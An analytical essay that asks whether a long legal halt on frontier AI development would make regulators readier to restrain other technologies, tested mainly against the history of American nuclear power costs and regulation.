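# Would a long halt on AI spread precautionary regulation to other technologies?

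## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A halt would be a legally enforced stop, lasting years or decades, to the development of more capable ones. Calls to stop this work became common in 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking for a six-month pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on the dangers of AI, wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium.

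Most of the dispute over a long halt on AI concerns AI's dangers and what people would lose by waiting, but some opponents also object that a halt would slow innovation in other fields. They argue that if a society forbids AI until somebody proves it safe, legislators and regulators will get used to that test and apply it to gene editing, new drugs or reactors. Their usual precedent is nuclear power, which they see as a promising technology made too expensive to build by rules that tightened after each scare. The usual reply is that AI is an exception because its dangers are on a different scale, so a government can forbid it without restricting other technologies.

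### What a halt would forbid

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought* (2023), summarised a debate on pausing AI among people who mostly thought AI dangerous. They agreed on little except what a working ban would contain. Governments would forbid training models with more computation than some limit, called a compute threshold, such as the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Smaller models and new uses of old ones would stay legal, or would be reviewed by an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Governments would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them.

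Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) described a broader version: a global pause, backed by regulation, on all investment in and work on general improvements to AI capabilities. It would also cover making the hardware most useful for large training runs, and any algorithmic advance that could contribute much to stronger models. The pause would end once it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before anyone went past that point. Such a law would restrain chipmakers and computer scientists directly, because its terms cover their work. That is a drawback of the halt itself, not an example of spread, which means restraint on one technology causing restraint on another that would otherwise have been unrestrained.

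A company can also stop by itself. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a laboratory that ends its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too, as it defines them, and moves the staff to safety and product work. This requires no new law or agency, so it lacks most of the ways a habit of prohibition could spread to other technologies, and the argument about spread gives little reason to oppose it.

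### Precaution, ratchets and dynamism

Opponents fear the habit that environmental law calls the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong form that people often confuse. The weak form entered global agreements with the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle applies only to these grave threats and does not ban any activity, and the words "cost-effective" allow states to consider a measure's drawbacks.

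The strong form of the precautionary principle moves the burden of proof. Its best-known source is a statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners agreed on at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in January 1998. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, its proponent, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. Read strictly, this means that an activity stays forbidden until its backers show it to be safe. Few people object to the weak form, and the argument about spread concerns the strong one. A halt could rest on either. A legislature might stop AI because it judged the odds of a catastrophe too high, or because no company had proved its models harmless, and these reasons would set quite different precedents for the next technology.

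A regulatory ratchet is a process in which rules tighten after scares or improvements and seldom loosen afterwards. The usual explanation is that officials are blamed for accidents, which have victims and a date, but rarely for excessive caution that keeps a medicine or reactor from ever existing. Alexander predicts that regulators will generally prevent bad things, and good things along with them. His examples are the FDA, San Francisco's housing authorities and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American reactors since 1975. He oversimplifies the nuclear history. He credits the NRC with a record free of major accidents, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. He also says it blocked every new plant until 2023, but reactors approved earlier kept entering service for many years. These errors don't affect his point that regulators prevent good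 things along with bad ones.

The ratchet supposedly damages technological dynamism, the rate at which an economy invents, builds and adopts new technology. Dynamism has no direct measure, so economists mostly use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. That figure changes for many reasons that have nothing to do with regulators.

### Four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument needs four things to be true.

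1. The halt lasts, for long enough that people get used to it.
2. It changes institutions and attitudes, so that agencies, statutes, courts or voters become readier to forbid.
3. That change reaches other technologies, and restrains some that would otherwise have gone ahead.
4. The result is materially slower progress across the economy.

The premise about duration would fail if halts on contested technologies usually ended on schedule, or if a halt on AI collapsed within a few years because some country defected. Alexander doubted in 2023 that anyone could maintain a halt forever. He tried an interactive forecasting tool that predicted the singularity, the point at which AI would transform the world beyond recognition, in 2040. When he drastically cut everyone's computing resources in the tool's settings, the latest date he could get was 2070. Thirty years is still plenty of time for a habit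 to form. Even a short halt might leave an agency behind, though the rest of the argument would be much weaker.

The claim about institutions and attitudes is harder to disprove, because "attitudes" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. A fair test would be to check whether comparable bans made the public warier of technology in general, and whether the laws that imposed them gave officials powers they could use on anything else. If neither happened, the premise is wrong. A halt could also have the opposite effect. It might discredit precaution for a generation if people came to see it as a blunder, or leave them calmer about everything else if they thought it had successfully dealt with the frightening case.

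The claim that the change reaches other technologies is the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about causes. Suppose a country restricts nuclear power, pesticides and genetically modified crops within twenty years. The first restriction may have led to the others, or all three may share a cause, such as the country becoming richer, more concerned about the environment, or less trustful of experts. If they share a cause, the later restrictions would have happened even without the first. To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know which restrictions came first, whether officials cited the earlier case or used the same agency and statute, and whether countries that left the first technology alone regulated the later ones less strictly. If those countries regulated the later technologies at least as strictly, the case for spread is weak.

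Restraint might well spread to other technologies without slowing overall progress much. It might fall on products of minor importance, or the engineers and money it displaced might be nearly as productive elsewhere. The premise that progress would slow holds only if the loss shows up in the economy as a whole.

Since all four must hold together, the chance that the argument succeeds is the product of the chance of the first and the chances of each later one given those before it:

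P = P(lasts) × P(changes attitudes | lasts) × P(reaches others | changes attitudes) × P(slows progress | reaches others)

The conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is fairly likely. If each of the four steps has a 70% probability, the product is about 24%, and at 50% it is about 6%. These probabilities are only illustrative, and a small chance of a very large loss can still deserve attention.

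Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also overstate the halt's effect. A society able to keep AI forbidden for forty years is probably cautious to begin with, and would be expected to restrain other technologies too. The later steps therefore look more probable once the first is granted, but because of that existing caution rather than the halt. The argument holds only if the halt itself makes other restrictions more likely.

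### Permanence is a separate worry

Writers on this subject often conflate the fear that AI development would never restart with the fear that precautionary regulation would spread to other technologies. Either could happen without the other. AI could stay forbidden for a century while biotechnology and space flight continue as before, or a halt could end after eight years but leave behind a licensing agency that then regulates robots and gene therapies.

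*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, clearly expresses the fear that a pause would become permanent. wolajacy argues that the steady fall in the price of computing (Moore's law) and growing investment drive AI forward. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. If a pause breaks the momentum, restarting it will be hard, so a pause probably amounts to an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up and only Moore's law still drives progress. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

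In this mechanism, investors leave AI because they have lost confidence, which doesn't require regulators outside AI to develop a habit of precaution. Other technologies would gain if the money then went into batteries or drug discovery. The mechanism also doesn't quite show that AI development would never restart, because a restart would need less investment as computing got cheaper, unless the halt also covered chips, as Karnofsky's version does.

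Katja Grace, a researcher who wants the public to hear more about the costs of unchecked AI, takes the opposite view on whether a halt would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. She compares people with this worry to a man on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its champions believe, and she sees no reason to think that the present generation will judge better than later ones. She seems right about forgetting, but her argument is less convincing for prohibitions that persist while everyone remembers what they prohibit, as with human cloning. Everything she says is also consistent with a halt of twenty-five years, which may not count as an "extremely long time" but would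 be long enough for the first premise.

### Barnett's indefinite pause

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett made the case about duration in detail in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay for the debate that Alexander summarised. He put the chance that society would impose such a pause at between 10% and 50%. To count, legal restrictions would have to delay the proliferation of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire and have no fixed, predictable expiry date, but they need not be permanent. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual labour.

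The estimate is Barnett's personal judgement, and its upper end is five times its lower end. It is also an estimate of how likely such restrictions are to arise at all, whereas the first premise is about how long a halt would last once a government had adopted it.

Barnett saw three ways a long halt on AI could come about. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have for human cloning and for changes to human DNA that children would inherit. They could impose a temporary stop and then extend it, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they could keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He says this happened to American nuclear power, whose capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

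Barnett concedes that many moratoriums end quickly. Biologists suspended work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed it, and he counts the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, as another short one. He contrasts these with the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made indefinite in 1963. He expects an AI halt to follow the second pattern by default, partly because nobody knows how to strictly prove a new AI system safe, particularly if the worry is that it will hide its intentions from examiners. He doubts that companies could meet such a standard within decades. He also argues that faster chips would accumulate during the halt, so lifting it would cause a sudden jump in capability (a "compute overhang"), and that this prospect would make governments more reluctant to lift it. People with other motives, such as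 workers afraid for their jobs, would also defend the ban.

The point about proof matters most, and it shows why the strong precautionary principle is relevant here. If the law requires proof of safety before release and no method of proof exists, a temporary halt cannot end. One advocate of restrictions objected in a comment under the essay that this misdescribes the aim. Research would continue during a moratorium, and experts could clear particular kinds of system as they learned to make them safe, much as states can ban nuclear tests while laboratories continue to study the physics. Barnett answered that "moratorium" ordinarily means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. They were largely discussing different policies, and the one that allows partial releases is less likely to become permanent.

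Barnett's argument about culture starts from enforcement. In 2023, the computation that might eventually suffice to train a human-level system, about 10^24 arithmetic operations on one estimate of what the brain does, cost around $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, three and a half halvings would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Algorithms improve even faster. In computer vision, by an estimate Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, which compounds to a factor of roughly ten thousand in a decade. Stopping this progress everywhere, against the wishes of countries that could grow immensely rich by cheating, would plausibly require a world government and a global police state, though Barnett admits he is uncertain.

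He argues that such a regime would do lasting harm to institutions and culture, and that the distrust and corruption it caused could outlast the halt. As evidence, he writes that eastern and western Germany had only small differences in political culture before the country's division, yet long after reunification people in the East remain substantially more likely to vote for socialist politicians. He also mentions the risk that, if the regime proved stable, its inhabitants might over centuries come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable, though he does not think this particularly plausible.

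The reasons for expecting delay are good ones, and they support the first premise. The German comparison bears on the second, but only for a halt enforced by a state with sweeping control. The East German state ran the schools, the press, the police and nearly all employment for four decades, and what outlasted it was a preference for socialist parties. That doesn't show that an agency licensing chip purchases would have a comparable lasting effect, or that the effect would be a dislike of new technology. Barnett comes closest to arguing for spread in the scenario where stasis comes to seem natural, and he has the least confidence in that scenario. His essay is mainly about permanence and cultural damage, so citing it as evidence that restraint on AI would reach other technologies overstates what he argues.

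### Can ordinary regulation do the job?

The claim that a long halt would lead to a police state drew the most resistance. One commenter thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, because people and states would give up the halt before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Alexander agreed with the sceptics. He said that treaties fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and that public support for a ban on AI would disappear once it interfered with people's laptops.

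Another reply, based on nuclear power, accepts Barnett's long delay but denies that it would involve a dystopia. No reactor approved after 1978 entered service in the United States until 2023. Nuclear energy was supposed to be the power of the future, so someone who learned this in 1978 might well have guessed that the cause would be a war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. None of these happened. An ordinary agency, then three years old, tightened its rules until new plants were unprofitable, and innovation continued in the rest of the economy. Research on geoengineering and human cloning has also stalled without upheaval, under institutions that already existed.

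On this view AI is no harder to restrain than those technologies, and in some respects it is easier. Only a handful of firms can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, and training a leading model takes a lot of expensive, conspicuous hardware. Barnett's figures for algorithmic progress also come from a period when money and talent were pouring into the field, and a halt would send both elsewhere. But researchers can work remotely, anyone can copy a finished model, and the rewards for breaking the halt may be enormous. The precedents also cover only about fifty years, so they offer some evidence about a halt of a century but very little about one of a thousand years. A police state would have no obvious advantage in sustaining a halt that long either, since any institution survives only if each new generation thinks it worth keeping.

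If this is correct, it helps the spread argument by making a lasting halt more believable, since a halt would not need a tyranny to sustain it. But it also removes Barnett's mechanism for cultural damage, which depended on the tyranny. Restraint might still spread in a much duller way, if a regulator gradually says no, the public stops noticing, and other regulators learn that refusal is safe. Alexander gives the example of California, which has come close to banning new houses without a police state, an outcome that people a century ago would have thought impossible.

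People who make the nuclear rejoinder also deny that precaution spread, because regulation of one industry did not stop progress in the others. They are right that progress continued, but the fourth premise requires only a moderate slowdown, and they accept that the restrictions on nuclear power probably did slow American growth somewhat. An economy that grows at 1.8% a year instead of 2% still more than doubles in 45 years, but it ends up about 8% poorer than it would have been, and the people living in it would not notice the loss. Detecting a loss of that size and tracing it to one industry's regulators requires a comparison with places or industries that escaped the same rules, starting with how the cost of reactors changed.

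## Did a regulatory ratchet make nuclear power expensive?

American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). These figures are in 2010 dollars and are overnight costs, meaning they exclude interest during construction.

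Hardly anyone disputes that nuclear power became more expensive. People disagree about how much of the increase came from safety rules, and whether those rules tightened because reactors were dangerous or because regulators have a bias towards tightening. Such a bias would make nuclear power a warning for other fields, since an agency in charge of gene therapy or AI might have it too.

### The regulator's incentives

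Regulation could ratchet up if officials are blamed for accidents but not equally for excessive caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official is deciding whether to require an extra backup pump in every new reactor. The pump would lower the chance of a serious accident over a reactor's life from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. An accident would cost the public $20 billion, so the pump is worth 0.0001 × $20 billion, or $2 million, per reactor. It costs $50 million, so the public would lose $48 million on every reactor required to have one.

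The official would lose her job and reputation, which she values at $1 million, if an accident happened that the pump would have prevented. Requiring the pump reduces her expected loss by 0.0001 × $1 million, or $100 per reactor, and she pays none of the $50 million, so she requires it. If an engineer shows ten years later that the pump is a waste of money, dropping the rule would gain her nothing and expose her to the $100 expected loss again. Officials with these incentives would therefore add rules easily and seldom remove them.

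Crawford (2021), reviewing *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* by the engineer Jack Devanney, says the NRC's staff mostly like nuclear power, but they have no target for how much of it gets built and earn no credit for approving a plant, so for them there is "no upside, only downside". Crawford adds that the NRC charges companies nearly $300 an hour to review their applications, so longer reviews bring in more money. But Congress didn't make the agency recover almost its whole budget from fees until 1990, so the fees can't explain what happened in the 1970s.

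The official has only a weak incentive to require the pump. She would not require it if complaints from the utility and its friends in Congress caused her even $200 worth of trouble. A ratchet therefore needs an agency that hears more from the people who fear accidents than from the people who pay for the rules. American regulators did not face that pressure at first. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) describes a comfortable arrangement between the utilities, a friendly committee of Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power before the NRC existed. Environmental groups, consumer advocates and ambitious state politicians broke up this arrangement in the 1970s. Congress abolished the AEC, and in 1977 it abolished the committee too. Officials could have been blamed for an accident in 1965 just as they could in 1980, yet reactors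 were cheap in 1965. The difference was the pressure on the agency, which a theory about the agency alone leaves out.

### Devanney's argument about ALARA

Devanney's *ALARA* offers a more specific explanation. American law limits the radiation dose that a nuclear plant may give to workers and the public, and under a further rule operators should keep doses below that limit, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The AEC proposed the idea in 1971 with "practicable" in place of "reasonably achievable", and the present wording dates from 1975. Devanney argues that regulators treat any safety measure as reasonable if nuclear power can pay for it and still compete with other sources of electricity.

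For example, suppose (with invented prices) that coal plants sell electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a reactor can produce it at 7. An inventor then designs a reactor that produces it at 5 cents. The regulator sees that this is 3 cents cheaper than coal, decides that the industry can reasonably afford more protection, and adds requirements until the new reactor's electricity costs nearly 8 cents. The inventor gains nothing from the cheaper design, so the next inventor won't attempt one.

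If the price of coal power rises to 11 cents, requirements grow until nuclear power costs 11 cents as well. When coal falls back to 7 cents, the requirements stay, and nobody can sell nuclear electricity at a profit. Devanney thinks this is roughly what happened. Fossil fuel became very expensive in the 1970s, and nuclear costs rose with it. By the time the real cost of coal power declined after 1980, orders for new reactors had stopped. Crawford adds that utilities were in such a hurry to get plants approved during the oil crises that they stopped arguing with the regulator.

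Crawford found the case compelling but said he was early in his research, and he wanted a clearer economic model, including how sensitive costs are to interest rates. Devanney also has a stake in the matter, since his company, ThorCon, is developing a reactor.

A bigger problem is that much of the book's evidence has little to do with ALARA. Crawford repeats Devanney's figures for the cable a plant needed, which rose from 670,000 yards in 1973 to 1,267,000 yards by 1978, partly because of a ban on sending several signals down one wire. He also describes a rule that designers must plan for a large coolant pipe instantly breaking clean through, which Devanney says cannot happen to steel pipes. These requirements might be excessive, but they guard against accidents, while ALARA as the law defines it is about the doses people receive when a plant is operating normally.

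### The price of a dose

The legal definition of ALARA also differs from Devanney's reading. It requires operators to weigh the economics of an improvement against its benefits to health and safety. An expensive measure with very little benefit is unreasonable under this definition, even if the operator could easily afford it.

The government went further and put a dollar value on avoiding radiation. A rem is a unit of dose, and a person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC gives the history in its *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022). In 1975 the commissioners valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000, when published estimates ran from $10 to $980. The agency raised the figure to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200, in 2014 dollars, in 2022. It got the newest figure by multiplying $9.0 million, the amount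 people would together pay to prevent one expected death, by 5.8 in 10,000, the estimated chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer.

A filter that costs $1 million and avoids 100 person-rem, for example, costs $10,000 per person-rem avoided. That is above every one of these cutoffs, so a regulator applying them would not require the filter, whether coal power sells at 5 cents or 15. On Devanney's reading, the filter would become reasonable once coal power was expensive enough.

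The cutoff has not steadily tightened either. Inflation reduced the real value of the original $1,000 by nearly two thirds before the NRC doubled it in 1995. Consumer prices rose a little more than fourfold between 1975 and 2014, so the 2022 figure is less than 20% stricter than the 1975 one. The rule on routine releases from power plants still contains the original $1,000.

In the earlier, 1995 edition of its report, the NRC said that the cutoff had had "relatively little effect" on the waste-treatment systems utilities proposed. Its staff had also used the $1,000 figure to screen extra protections against severe accidents at two plants, Limerick and Comanche Peak. They looked more closely at any protection that came within a factor of ten of being worth the money, but required no design changes. If the agency had been adding requirements until they used up the industry's whole margin, it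 would have required some.

But the cutoffs did not apply to every rule. The $1,000 figure entered the NRC's general guidance on costs and benefits only in December 1977, after years of rapid rule-making, and the agency admitted in 1995 that a number of its analyses had never calculated the dose avoided. Rules the NRC considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public don't have to pass a cost-benefit test, which gives an official worried about blame a reason to put an expensive rule in that category.

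The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants more building, also objects that every country and the US Navy have adopted ALARA, yet many of them build reactors for much less than American utilities do. ALARA is probably a minor cause of high American costs. The accident rules are a more likely explanation, and most of them came in two waves.

### Calvert Cliffs

Utilities ordered reactors in large numbers in the 1960s. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history that the NRC sponsored, calls this the "great bandwagon market". By Devanney's data, costs fell steadily until about 1970. The early prices understate what the plants cost to build, because manufacturers sold about a dozen of them at fixed prices and lost money on them. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, is critical of regulators but traces part of the later trouble to this boom. In its view, subsidies encouraged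 too many designs and too rapid an increase in the size of plants, and the failures came a decade later.

In July 1971, opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, won a lawsuit against the AEC in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They had sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" while others argued before it. The AEC itself had to consider the environment at every stage. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, the AEC had until recently looked only at radiation, and now also had to study a broad range of "conventional" effects.

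The Supreme Court never heard this case, because the AEC chose not to appeal, though Ted Nordhaus attributes the ruling to the Court in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024). The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that autumn not to expect the agency to fight its battles.

Licensing stopped for about 18 months while the AEC rewrote its procedures. An owner needed a construction permit to start building and an operating licence to start running, and Benson measured how long the reviews took, on average, for plants on either side of the ruling:

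| Months of review | Approved before the ruling | Under review when it came | Applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 14 | 40 | 33 |
| Operating licence | 21 | 46 | 82 |

Benson points out that reviews for construction permits were already getting longer in the late 1960s, before the ruling. Environmental paperwork also cannot explain why reviews for operating licences kept lengthening through the 1970s, long after the AEC had learned to handle it. Nordhaus reports that reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more than earlier ones, a real increase but a small one compared with a ninefold rise.

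Safety rules were multiplying at the same time. In January 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactor cores. The hearings lasted 18 months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. The AEC then applied its new standards even to reactors that already had licences. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst quoted by the Institute for Progress, counted 21 official guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. An industry group estimated that changes of this kind doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity over the decade, and tripled the engineering. According to a separate estimate from 1980, regulation had raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

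Many of the changes applied to plants that were already partly built. A utility could get its construction permit with a preliminary design and work out the details during construction, which left room for the regulator to alter them. Crawford gives the example of Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee. Construction began in 1968, and the owner expected to finish in 1973 for $300 million. Federal auditors found in 1974 that new requirements had led to 23 changes that made workers add to what they had built or tear it out and rebuild it. Sequoyah opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. General inflation would have turned $300 million into a little under $800 million over those years, so the plant cost more than twice the original estimate in real terms.

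Komanoff explains why such changes cost more than the parts involved. Altering one system often meant altering those connected to it, and deliveries arrived in the wrong order. Contractors could not know what they would have to build, so they insisted on having all their costs reimbursed, which left them little reason to economise. A strict but stable rule can also be expensive, but a utility can design for it.

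### Three Mile Island

The second wave followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 and introduced hundreds of new requirements, which also covered plants already operating or under construction.

Nordhaus had measured the effect with Jessica Lovering and Arthur Yip in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They compared American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident with those under construction at the time that later entered service. The later group's median overnight cost was 2.8 times as high, and its median construction time was 2.2 times as long. Within this group, plants that took longer to build also tended to cost more, even though overnight cost excludes interest. The three concluded that delays, licensing and forced alterations were driving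 up costs.

Their comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect because it sorts plants by when they finished. This puts the slow plants in the later group, and slow plants are expensive whatever the reason for the delay. Suppose two utilities each start a reactor in 1972. One finishes in six years, so its plant counts as "before". The other has trouble with its contractors and takes twelve, so its plant counts as "after", though the accident may have had nothing to do with its problems.

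The Institute for Progress also reports a much lower estimate, that the post-accident safety changes added 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the materials cost. The gap between 15% and 180% comes partly from this sorting and partly from other problems of the early 1980s. Some of it must also come from the difference between designing a change into a new plant and imposing it on a site with thousands of workers.

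### What the money bought

The most detailed study of the rise is *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at MIT (2020). They first collected overnight costs for 107 American plants and found that the cost of a plant rose by 115% with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. In most industries, cost falls each time total production doubles.

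They then looked at standard designs. Four had enough capacity to test, and all four became more expensive as utilities built more of them. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Repeating a design was not enough to control costs in the United States, although plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything around it.

The researchers used a government database that divides the cost of a plant into 61 accounts, and followed one design, a large Westinghouse reactor, from 1976 to 1987. The reactor hardly changed over that period, and indirect costs caused 72% of the increase in the plant's cost. These are the costs of organising the work, such as engineering services, on-site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the concrete, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

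Regulation and bad management could explain this pattern equally well, since new rules also create work for engineers and inspectors. In 1988, the database's compilers listed several causes, including the spread of safety rules and codes, designers' reactions to them, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. Most of these can be traced to regulation in some way, but the compilers did not say how much each had contributed.

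Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated regulation's share of the rise in cost for only one structure, the containment building, which is the airtight shell around the reactor. They attributed roughly 30% of the rise in its direct costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety personnel and procedures interfering with work on site. Those direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and about 80% of their rise came after 1987, mainly because a newer Westinghouse design has a much thicker steel shell. The figure people most often take from the study, that regulation caused "about a third" of the increase in plant costs, is therefore a misreading. The Institute for Progress, for instance, says that at least 30% of the increase between 1976 and 1988 came from regulation.

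The one-third figure is therefore not an estimate for whole plants, and it is weak evidence about the 1970s. It could also be too low for the containment building, because safety rules may have contributed to the other causes. The researchers attributed another 30% or so to research and design changes, some of which were made partly for safety. They attributed most of the rest to "worsening despite doing", meaning that crews got slower for reasons such as poor morale, and constant rule changes can damage morale. The researchers say they could not separate these effects.

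### Wasted hours, interest and demand

Whatever the cause, work on nuclear sites became much slower. Between 1976 and 1987, the steel that crews installed per hour fell by 40% and the concrete by 50%. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by about 14% over the period that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, so the general decline explains only a small part of this. The sharpest drop at nuclear sites came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

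A 1980 study of craft workers found that in a typical week each worker lost 11 hours waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding or poor coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Changes in the rules would most directly cause rework, the smallest of the three losses. They can also disrupt deliveries and schedules, but regulation doesn't fully explain why workers spent more than a day a week waiting for materials and tools.

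Interest, which overnight cost excludes, also made plants more expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite government figures in which it made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. If a plant's overnight cost is $1 billion, its total cost is $1.54 billion in the earlier case (1 ÷ 0.65) and $2.86 billion in the later one (1 ÷ 0.35). With no change in overnight cost, the increase in interest would therefore have made a plant 86% more expensive to its owner. Regulation caused part of this increase, because slow reviews added years of interest, but the NRC did not cause the period's high interest rates.

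Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had forecast. Benson notes that weak demand and trouble raising money were among the main reasons utilities delayed or suspended construction, so some of the long waits in the records were the owners' choice. Utilities were already cancelling many plants before the accident at Three Mile Island. Nordhaus, who thinks regulation was decisive, concedes that the way states regulated electricity made matters worse. A monopoly that can recover its costs from customers has little reason to keep them down.

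The same mixture of causes appears in recent projects. Even the libertarian Cato Institute blames the latest delays in the United States, France and Finland on design choices and mismanagement as well as heavy regulation.

### Reactors in other countries

If regulators' incentives were the main cause, nuclear costs should have risen wherever a safety agency existed. Costs did rise in most countries into the 1980s, then levelled off. But the American increase was unusually steep, even though other governments also wanted safe reactors.

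France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, at much lower cost than American ones and 2.6 years faster on average. Its single state-owned utility refused to change a design in the middle of a series. The head of the utility said that when an engineer had a brilliant idea, the company filed it for the next series. Later plants within a series tended to be cheaper, but costs rose with each new series. The newest French design has two containment shells and four independent backup cooling systems, and its flagship project at Flamanville has suffered from requirements that changed while factories were making the components. France seems to have something like a ratchet too, but for a long time it operated between series rather than during construction.

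South Korea is the only country where costs seem to have fallen steadily, though some experts doubt the figures because they come from its utility and have no independent audit. The Korean company that built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates went about 25% over budget, which is good by industry standards. The fourth reactor cost half as much as the first.

China also builds nuclear plants cheaply. The MIT Climate Portal lists it with South Korea, India and Russia as countries that consistently build plants for less than $3,000 per kilowatt. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia at about $15,700 per kilowatt, including financing. The two figures may not cover the same items, Chinese wages are lower, and Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified costs from China, Japan and South Korea hardly exist. Still, accounting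 differences alone cannot explain a fivefold gap.

The US Navy is perhaps the best comparison, because it also builds reactors in the United States. It follows ALARA, uses overlapping layers of protection and has never had a major reactor accident. It has often managed to control its costs, partly by fixing designs early and reusing them, as when it put one model of reactor into 98 submarines. Nuclear ships still cost more than conventional ones, about one and a half times as much according to a 1961 Navy study, so stable rules alone don't make a reactor cheap.

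These cases suggest that strict safety standards do less damage than standards that keep changing in a system where courts, states and a nervous agency can all reopen a design. This weakens a simple version of the spread argument, in which a cautious regulator is enough to ruin an industry.

### Did the rules make reactors safer?

A regulatory ratchet is harmful when it produces rules that cost more than they are worth, but some of the rules of the 1970s were clearly worth having. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault, and they had similarly overlooked tornadoes. Regulators and companies had also thought a meltdown was almost impossible before one happened at Three Mile Island, after relatively few years of operation.

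Benson tried to measure what longer reviews achieved. Since 1984, operators have had to report a standard list of minor safety incidents to the NRC, such as an emergency shutdown or a backup system that fails to start. He compared 115 reactors of similar age, size and circumstances up to 2020, and found that those that waited 1% longer for an operating licence reported about 0.4% fewer incidents. Average review times rose almost fourfold after Calvert Cliffs. On this estimate, that increase corresponds to 42% fewer reports (3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58).

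Benson stresses that this is a correlation. A careful utility might take longer over its application and also run its plant better. Longer reviews for construction permits had no such association with safety, and neither did state governments' objections, although the objections slowed licensing. His other results are evidence against crediting the stricter designs of the 1970s with making reactors safer. Newer reactors reported no fewer incidents than older ones. Incident reports from the same reactors fell by about 97% between 1984 and 2020, which must be mostly due to better operation. AIER credits the utilities, which began sharing good practice after Three Mile Island.

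Minor incidents are also a poor measure of the most important danger, a large release of radiation, which the rules after 1979 were meant to prevent. The United States has not had such a release, but it might not have had one without those rules either.

About two million people lived within 50 miles of Three Mile Island, and the accident gave them an average dose of no more than about 2 millirem each, a fraction of the dose from a chest X-ray. That adds up to at most 4,000 person-rem. The NRC values each person-rem at $5,200, which puts the harm to public health at about $21 million, very little compared with what the industry spent on its response. But the accident mattered because it showed that a worse one was possible. If the new rules prevented even a small chance of a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, some of them were well worth their cost. Nobody has done that calculation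 rule by rule, so it is impossible to know how many were.

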